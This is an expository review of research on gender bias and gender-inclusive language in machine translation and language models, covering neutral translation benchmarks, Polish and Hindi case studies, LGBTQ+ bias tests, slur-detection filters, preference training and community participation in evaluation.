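The models were good at labelling, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94 out of 1. They usually kept the gender when the English specified one. But they often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then translated it with masculine or feminine words. For many combinations of model and language, fewer than half of the sentences labelled "neutral" were translated neutrally. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, did best overall, and results were worst for Italian and Greek.

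The researchers then examined which parts of the prompt most influenced Qwen's output. The "neutral" label contributed about equally to neutral and wrongly gendered translations, so producing the right label did little to steer the translation. The examples of neutral translations and the written guidelines had more influence.

The models had instructions to avoid both paired forms and neomorphemes, so a German translation with *Rentnerinnen und Rentner* ("female and male pensioners") would fail, although many people would call it inclusive. mGeNTE tests only one of the four approaches in the table above, so a low score doesn't always mean that a translation used the masculine default. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three produced identical wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

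Models can also overuse neutral wording. *FairTranslate* (2025), a test of English–French translation, reports that four language models did best on masculine sentences and worst on inclusive ones. Yet mentioning neutral language in the prompt led the models to make every sentence neutral, so the prompt also had to tell them to use ordinary masculine or feminine forms in non-inclusive sentences. Savoldi and colleagues warn that COMET, one of the two quality metrics used in *FairTranslate*, can score masculine forms higher, which might explain part of the gap between masculine and inclusive sentences.

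The masculine default was still common in studies from 2026. Both models tested in *ConGA* chose masculine forms when the English was ambiguous. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), on Basque, found that every system tested also preferred masculine forms for gender-neutral job words. The mGeNTE results, however, come from models released in 2024, so current chatbots may be much better at neutral translation.

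### Polish and Hindi

Polish marks gender on nouns, adjectives and many verb forms, and its masculine words often refer to women too. Writers sometimes mix feminine and masculine forms, as in *niemiecka polityk, Ursula von der Leyen*, where the adjective "German" is feminine but "politician" is masculine. Fully removing gender is hardly possible, since even *osoba* ("person"), which can refer to anyone, is grammatically feminine.

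Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, chose mainly to make women visible. Human editors rewrote Polish texts, and nearly 78% of their changes paired masculine and feminine forms, either in full, with a slash or with a star. The researchers trained language models on 23,532 of these examples and compared the words each model changed with those the editors had changed.

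The best model, Bielik-11B, had an F1 score of 0.5 out of 100 before training and 68.7 afterwards. Giving the untrained model detailed written guidelines raised the score only to 3.1. It then made about 15% of the required changes, but over 98% of the changes it made were unnecessary or wrong. The trained model still missed about a third of the required changes. Training lowered its score on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

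Translation into Polish improved less clearly. On the human-written test, the untrained model scored 41.5 on a standard quality metric, while versions trained without guidelines scored about 34. The metric measures overlap with a reference translation, so a good inclusive translation can get a lower score for using different words.

Wróblewska and Żuk left out non-binary forms because Polish speakers have not yet settled on any. This avoids imposing a form that few people use, but forms become standard partly through use. If writing assistants produce a growing share of Polish text and leave out non-binary forms until one is standard, they may delay the emergence of a standard form.

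Hindi has nearly the opposite problem, because its ordinary grammar can hide a gender that is clear in the English. "She completed the project" becomes *usne projekt pūrā kiyā*. *Usne* can mean "he" or "she", and the verb is masculine because it agrees with "project". The sentence is fluent, but readers can't tell that a woman did the work.

In *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 15,750 examples where the English indicated a gender. An automatic check found that the translations preserved it only 11% of the time. The researchers tried two remedies, each of which chose among several candidate translations. The first preferred candidates that avoided the construction that hides gender. The second could add a word such as *mahilā* ("woman") where the grammar would otherwise hide the gender.

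Two Hindi speakers compared the results with the original translations on 150 examples. Adding words raised the share of translations that preserved gender from 10.3% to 81.3%, but average fluency fell from 4.36 to 3.37 out of 5. The speakers preferred the original in 42.3% of judgements and the new version in 39.3%, with ties in the rest. Avoiding the construction barely reduced fluency, but it raised the share that preserved gender by only 8.3 percentage points.

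Savi and colleagues describe gender in the English text as something the writer chose to express. That is true of "the woman completed the project" but less convincing for "she", since English writers who know someone's pronoun normally have to use it. Readers' preferences were evenly split, which suggests that they don't always miss this information when it is left out. But keeping the clearest gender cues lowered fluency by only 0.09 points, so there is little reason to drop them.

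Machine translation from Hindi into English often adds a gender that the original doesn't specify. Hindi third-person pronouns don't show gender, so "they" would often be a faithful translation. Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*, tested Google Translate on sentences about occupations. It used "she" or a related word in 16% of them and a neutral word in 27%, which leaves about 57% for "he". Other Hindi sentences do show gender in their grammar. *Don't Overlook the Grammatical Gender* (2023) found that most systems were no better than random guessing at using those clues, though Google Translate did better.

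### What translation services offer

In 2018, Google began to show two English translations of some Turkish sentences. *O bir doktor*, which doesn't specify gender, produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". According to Google Research's *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, the system detected gender-neutral sentences, generated a translation for each gender and checked the translations for accuracy. Google later extended the feature to English–Spanish.

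Google's *Get gendered translations* explains that the feature covers single words in several languages and short phrases or sentences in fewer. The two versions appear alphabetically by label, so in English the feminine one comes first. At launch, Google said it was considering how to handle non-binary gender, but in June 2026 its help page still described a choice between feminine and masculine results.

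When a system shows both versions, users learn that the original was ambiguous and can pick the right one. This works less well when a sentence mentions more people. A sentence about three people of unknown gender has eight possible combinations of masculine and feminine, and few users want to read eight translations. A neutral version would avoid this, and for Turkish into English it would often need only "they". Sun and colleagues suggested offering one alongside the gendered versions. People who translate with a chatbot can already ask for neutral wording, though the mGeNTE results are a reason to check the output.

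### The dispute over visibility

Some feminists object that neutral wording hides women. Readers who picture a man when they read *Arzt* may also picture one when they read "someone from the medical team", whereas *Ärztin* makes it explicit that the doctor may be a woman. English supports this worry, since many people picture a man even when they read a neutral word like "surgeon".

*Gender-Neutral Language Use in the Context of Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Kostikova, 2023) reviews research on how readers respond to gender-fair wording. Readers pictured men less often with gender-fair wording than with masculine defaults, and in one line of research gender-fair wording led to more favourable hiring decisions about women. Because "gender-fair" covers both neutral words and paired forms, these results support dropping the masculine default but don't show what should replace it. Kostikova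 adds that the evidence is inconclusive on whether paired forms remove the bias towards men.

Paired forms also name only two genders. Kostikova draws on the linguist López, who distinguishes indirect non-binary language, which avoids gender, from direct non-binary language, which uses new pronouns and endings. The indirect kind suits mixed groups, while the direct kind shows openly that the writer recognises non-binary people. A neutral paraphrase may disappoint someone who wants that recognition, for much the same reason that it may disappoint a feminist who wants to see *Ärztin*. The gender star is meant to satisfy both, but its spelling is unfamiliar.

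Several language authorities, including the Real Academia Española for Spanish and the official spelling council for German, discourage new forms. The Spanish academy argued in 2020 that using the masculine for mixed groups loses no information about who is in them. That may be true of the dictionary meaning, but it doesn't show whom readers picture.

Sitaram and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, asked ten native speakers of each of 42 languages and dialects to rate an inclusive style guide for their language from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.2. Welsh speakers rated their guide 4.8, English and Spanish speakers 4.7, and Hebrew speakers 3.4. German speakers in Germany rated theirs 3.7, mainly because they disagreed about the gender star. One Croatian speaker compared the changes to installing "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson".

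These scores can't be used to rank the four approaches, because each language had its own guide with different advice. Ten people are also too few to represent a language, and 76% of participants had training in linguistics, so the group wasn't typical of readers. The comments are more informative. Participants complained about sentences that broke grammatical rules or were tiring to read, and many expected political hostility.

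The researchers revised the guides in response. The German guide now recommends the star sparingly, and only if the user has already used it. The researchers added the guides to GPT-4o's instructions for summarising meetings and had native speakers evaluate the summaries in 27 languages. The share that assumed someone's gender without evidence fell from 70% to 24%, and the share that got a stated gender wrong fell from 26% to 14%. Quality rose slightly, but errors about stated gender became a little more common in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian.

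### An experiment with readers

The dispute is partly factual, and researchers could test that part. They could randomly give readers one of four versions of the same German article, written with masculine defaults, paired forms, neutral paraphrases or gender stars. Readers would then continue the story and name each character, which would show whom they had pictured. Researchers would also measure reading speed, comprehension and whether readers felt the text included them.

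The visibility objection would lose its main factual support if readers of the neutral version imagined as many women as readers of the paired version did. If they imagined fewer, writers would have a good reason to keep *Ärztin* in the text. Critics of the gender star would have a stronger case if the star still slowed readers down after several weeks of regular use than if the effect disappeared within a few pages. Studies should include enough people with dyslexia, learners of German and screen-reader users to analyse each group separately, since an average could hide serious difficulty for them.

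The experiment would need about 1,530 readers for each version, or 6,120 in all, to detect a difference between 40% and 45% of characters imagined as women, with one character per reader. Few of these readers would be non-binary, so the researchers would have to recruit more separately to learn whether non-binary readers prefer the star or a neutral paraphrase.

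## What inclusive practice asks for beyond measurement

Non-binary readers who join only the final test of a translation system can say which wording they prefer, but someone else has already chosen the options. Many critics want the people a system affects to have a say earlier, when a team decides what to build, which data to collect and what counts as an error. They also want a way to correct mistakes after release. A development team could turn these demands into six steps:

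| Step | Main cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| State a theory of gender and whom the system might harm | A few hours of writing | Argument and one anecdote |
| Ask affected people what to test and how to label it | Recruitment and pay | Reveals errors, but untested against ordinary panels |
| Have native speakers revise the instructions for each language | Recruitment and pay | Fewer errors than with no instructions |
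| Test the model after each round of training | Computing and analysis | Reveals when a bias grows |
| Monitor the system after release | Repeated tests | Argument |
| Let people correct errors and reach a human | Reviewers' time | Argument |

The third step has the best evidence, but even that comes from summaries of fictional meetings and not from people using a product.

### Stating assumptions about gender and harm

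In 2020 the Second Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing required a bias statement with every paper, according to Devinney and colleagues. Authors had to say what harm their research concerned and who suffered it, and reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed the statements.

Devinney and colleagues want authors to state their theory of gender too, because "harmful to women" is unclear until the authors say whom they count as women. For example, a team whose program sends reminders for cervical screening would have to say whether it selects patients by registered gender, stated identity or which organs they have. People who disagree about the word "woman" could all do this, and readers could see which patients each definition would miss.

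The anecdote in the table comes from the researchers themselves, who noticed the shortage of non-binary people in their news articles when they checked their data against their definition. They don't compare papers that had bias statements with papers that didn't, and they warn that a statement is less useful when authors treat it as a box to tick before submission. The case that bias statements benefit users therefore rests on argument, but writing one takes only a few hours.

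### Asking people which stereotypes have harmed them

Researchers who write a bias test by themselves can include only the stereotypes they think of. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) instead asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. The test uses 182 phrases from their answers, such as the claim that transgender people are faking their identity. Combining these with names, pronouns and sentence templates gave 45,540 sentence pairs. Each pair makes the same claim once about an LGBTQ+ person or group and once about a straight or cisgender one.

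The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the LGBTQ+ version the higher probability, so 50 means no preference. Twenty models, all small by current standards, averaged 66.5. Overall scores hid large differences between groups. GPT-2 Medium scored 55.8 overall, fairly close to the ideal of 50, but 97.3 on stereotypes about asexual people and 27.2 on those about transgender people.

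The researchers also tested whether text from the community reduces bias more than news about it. They had set out this hypothesis in *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), as a testable version of the intuition that communities should help to reduce discrimination against them. They trained 16 models further on about 4.1 million sentences of news about LGBTQ+ issues, or on a similar amount of text from tweets. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with news and to 49.5 with tweets. (The paper reports slightly larger reductions because of an arithmetic error for one model.)

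The advantage of tweets is smaller than it looks, because half of the models trained on tweets scored below 50. These models linked the stereotypes more with straight and cisgender people, and their low scores cancel out high ones in the average. The average distance from 50 fell from 16.5 points to 9.2 with news and 7.5 with tweets. News worked better than tweets against stereotypes about non-binary people. The researchers selected the tweets by hashtag, not by author. Many of the hashtags were slogans against anti-transgender laws, so the tweets may have helped because they were supportive, regardless of who wrote them.

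The survey clearly shaped the content of the test. Felkner and colleagues didn't compare the test with one that researchers had written alone, so it is less certain how much the survey improved it.

### Labelling posts that contain slurs

Affected people can also help decide what counts as a correct answer. Words like "queer" have been used as slurs, but some transgender and non-binary people use them without hostility. A filter that reacts to the words alone will remove their posts.

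For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues chose 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet contained a slur that seemed harmless, but the filter Detoxify had rated the tweet highly toxic. The researchers then made new versions of each tweet with eight different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators labelled the posts, with two annotators per post. They judged each post twice, first as if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then as if the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

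In 464 posts, the text indicated that the author belonged to the group, for example through the word "us". The table shows how five programs did on these posts. For the last two columns, the researchers told the program that the author was a group member and gave it four worked examples.

| Program | Flags that were right (%) | Harmful posts caught (%) | Flags that were right, with help (%) | Harmful posts caught, with help (%) |
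|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 4 | 60 | – | – |
| Perspective | 8 | 47 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 93 | 10 | 73 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 87 | 14 | 73 |
| Mistral | 8 | 73 | 19 | 33 |

The percentages suggest that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so even a good filter would have raised many false alarms for each correct flag. But GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 280 posts to catch 14 harmful ones, including about 60% of the harmless posts. Making the filters more lenient would not solve the problem, because Detoxify and Perspective caught fewer than half of the posts that annotators considered harmful when they imagined an outsider had written them.

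These error rates apply to hard cases, since the researchers picked tweets that Detoxify had already rated as toxic. All five programs are also now old. Dorn and colleagues had no labels from ordinary annotators, so they can't show how much the choice of annotators mattered. Their study does suggest that filters could be improved by making better use of clues like "us", which needs no database of users' genders.

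### Revising instructions with native speakers

Sitaram and colleagues found that GPT-4o's meeting summaries contained far fewer unfounded assumptions about gender when the model used style guides that native speakers had helped to revise. This is the strongest available evidence that consultation improves a system's output. However, the researchers compared these summaries only with ones made without any guide, so the original guides might have produced much of the same improvement. A third set of summaries, made with the original guides, would show what the consultation added.

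### How preference training can carry exclusion into chatbots

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer. Suppose 100 people compare two replies about someone who goes by "xe". One reply uses "xe" and the other uses "he". Forty people choose the correct reply, including the only two who go by "xe" themselves, and 60 choose "he" because it reads more naturally. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to represent such choices, gives each reply a reward $r$ such that

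$$P(\text{people prefer the "he" reply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{he}} - r_{\text{xe}})}}$$

For the probability to be 0.6, the reward for the "he" reply must be 0.41 higher. Training then makes such replies more likely, even if no rater meant to exclude anyone.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict people's choices and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without that extra model. The reward is then implicit in how much the training changes the probability of a reply. Apart from a constant factor, it is

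$$\text{reward} = \log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the reply's probability before preference training and $p_{\text{after}}$ its probability afterwards. A reply that becomes twice as likely has a reward of 0.69.

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, tested 16 versions of older open models. The models continued openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether the result portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones:

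| Model | Base | Example answers | Preferences only | Example answers, then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Preference training alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Training on example answers and then on preferences, which developers do more often, widened the gap in three of the four models. In Llama 13B, nearly all of that increase came from the example answers.

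Ovalle and colleagues suggest an explanation. The preference data include insults and other abusive material, partly to show a model how to refuse. Preference training uses both the better and the worse reply, so a model can learn the difference. If developers reuse the data as example answers, they include only the preferred replies, and the model may learn to copy any stigma in them. The researchers didn't test this, but they found that references to gender-diverse people were unevenly spread across the data. A search for terms such as "transgender" found 1,043 examples in a collection from Reddit, including debates about transgender athletes, but only 12 in another collection.

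A negative portrayal can be sympathetic, as in a story about discrimination. In one continuation, a person is "living a lie" and afraid of being fired if the bosses find out. Such things happen, but a chatbot that gives most transgender characters a tragic life misrepresents transgender people, even if each story is plausible.

The researchers also measured the implicit rewards, using 15,600 pairs from WinoQueer. In seven of the eight versions with preference training, the stigmatising claim about gender-diverse people got the higher reward in significantly more than half of the pairs. The share reached 91.5% for Llama 13B after both kinds of training. The rewards were a poor guide to what the models wrote, though. In Llama 7B, trained only on preferences, the claim about gender-diverse people got the higher reward in 83% of pairs, but this version had the smallest gap of any with preference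 training. In Pythia 2.8B after both kinds of training, the share was close to even, at 51%, but the gap was more than twice as large.

Later studies also give reasons to check this stage of training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting a model to favour a particular group's views wasn't enough to fix this. Of the five models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined closely, the one with the cleanest results on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. *Aligning to What?* (2025) concluded that current preference training is inadequate for reducing bias, but its tests were about race.

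A developer can find where a gap appears by running the same test before and after each round of training. This takes little extra work if the company already stores the intermediate versions. Few companies seemed to do it for gender-diverse people when Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the public documents of 15 leading families of chat models. The bias tests in those documents focused on women and men, and only the documents for Claude models described a bias test on preference data. Users benefit from such tests only if the developer then changes the data or the training to close the gap.

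### Monitoring and correction after release

Dev and colleagues call for research on monitoring systems over time, and for companies to be open about how well their products work for non-binary people. They also want people harmed by a system to be able to give feedback, have a human intervene and get a better outcome.

*Learning from the Outliers* (Ovalle, 2024) gives an example in which the writing assistant Grammarly marked "xe" as a mistake and suggested "he". A user can ignore the suggestion, but that doesn't help the next person who writes "xe". Feedback that reaches the developers could lead to a correction for everyone.

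Reports miss people who give up on a product without complaining, so developers also need to repeat a fixed set of tests with each update. They can't safely rely on another model to judge the results. In the study by Sitaram and colleagues, GPT-4o and native speakers barely agreed on which summaries got someone's gender wrong. Their agreement score was 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

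Human review is expensive but not prohibitively so. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts a week, users appeal 1,000 of the removals, and each appeal takes a reviewer five minutes. That is about 83 hours a week, or roughly two full-time jobs. The reviewers need to understand how the community uses words, or they will repeat the filter's mistakes. An appeals process also doesn't help people who don't know that a system made the decision, as is often the case for rejected job applicants.

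The call for an appeal process has support from people it is meant to help. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 16 queer conference attendees assessed four kinds of AI system. The group that discussed content moderation wanted a way to report wrong flags and get a timely response. A company could test the effect of appeals by offering them to a random half of its users and comparing how many wrongly removed posts it restores in each half.

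### Who takes part and what they risk

The groups spent 30 minutes of the 90-minute workshop analysing their systems. In all four cases, they traced harms to early decisions about what problem to solve and what data to collect. They also saw benefits. A mental health chatbot, for example, might do more good than harm for a queer teenager who can't safely see a therapist. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar answers and that they have no conventional audit for comparison. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI, so other users might have noticed different problems.

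Larger panels can be unrepresentative too. WinoQueer's respondents were mostly American, and young people were overrepresented. Sitaram and colleagues consulted about 420 speakers of 42 languages and dialects. Only 2% of them, about eight people, were non-binary, so most of the languages had no non-binary participant.

Pay affects who can take part. The survey by Dev and colleagues was unpaid, while Sitaram and colleagues paid at least $22 an hour. At $22 an hour, paying two people to label each of Dorn and colleagues' posts would cost about $1,300, assuming 872 posts at two minutes each. Most companies could afford that, but the work can be distressing. Participants in the workshop worried about queer annotators who read hatred of people like themselves all day. In countries that criminalise queer people, these annotators may be unable to explain their distress or complain without risking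 prosecution.

Being identified is a risk for researchers as well. Devinney and colleagues advise them to consider how their background affects their work but don't recommend disclosing that background, because doing so can be dangerous for members of minorities. For the same reason, a company that wants advice from transgender people should let them give it without being named in the results.

Members of a community also disagree with one another. Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed on 83% of posts when they imagined an author from the group, and on 69.5% when they imagined an outsider. The researchers removed 88 cases in which one annotator considered a post harmful and the other harmless. Removing them makes the test cleaner, but a real filter has to handle such posts. A platform could keep both labels and send similar posts to a human reviewer instead of removing them automatically.

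### When English categories don't fit

Dev and colleagues acknowledge that Western terms such as "non-binary" and "transgender" can't accurately describe many identities elsewhere. Their examples include the muxe of Oaxaca in Mexico and the jogappa of Karnataka in India. The same problem affects South Asia's long-established hijra community and kathoey people in Thailand. Some people in these groups may be comfortable with an English label, but a form that offers only "woman", "man" and "non-binary" makes the rest choose a category that isn't theirs.

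Adding hijra people to an English-language test like WinoQueer would not be enough, because its phrases come mostly from Americans and may leave out prejudices that hijra people encounter. A better test would begin with a new survey in the languages that hijra people speak. Translation systems could keep a word like *muxe* and add a short explanation, instead of using a misleading equivalent or an insulting one, like the English word some systems have used for *kathoey*.

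Forms could let people describe their gender in their own words, as Larson's did. Researchers would still have to group the answers, and publishing very small groups could identify someone. To address this, researchers could ask participants how to group the answers, or report some answers only as descriptions.

Consulting speakers of a language doesn't guarantee that these groups have a say. The study by Sitaram and colleagues covers 42 languages and dialects, none of them South Asian. It includes Thai, but the survey reported gender in English categories. A kathoey participant might have answered "woman", "non-binary" or neither, so readers can't tell from the published percentages whether any kathoey people took part.
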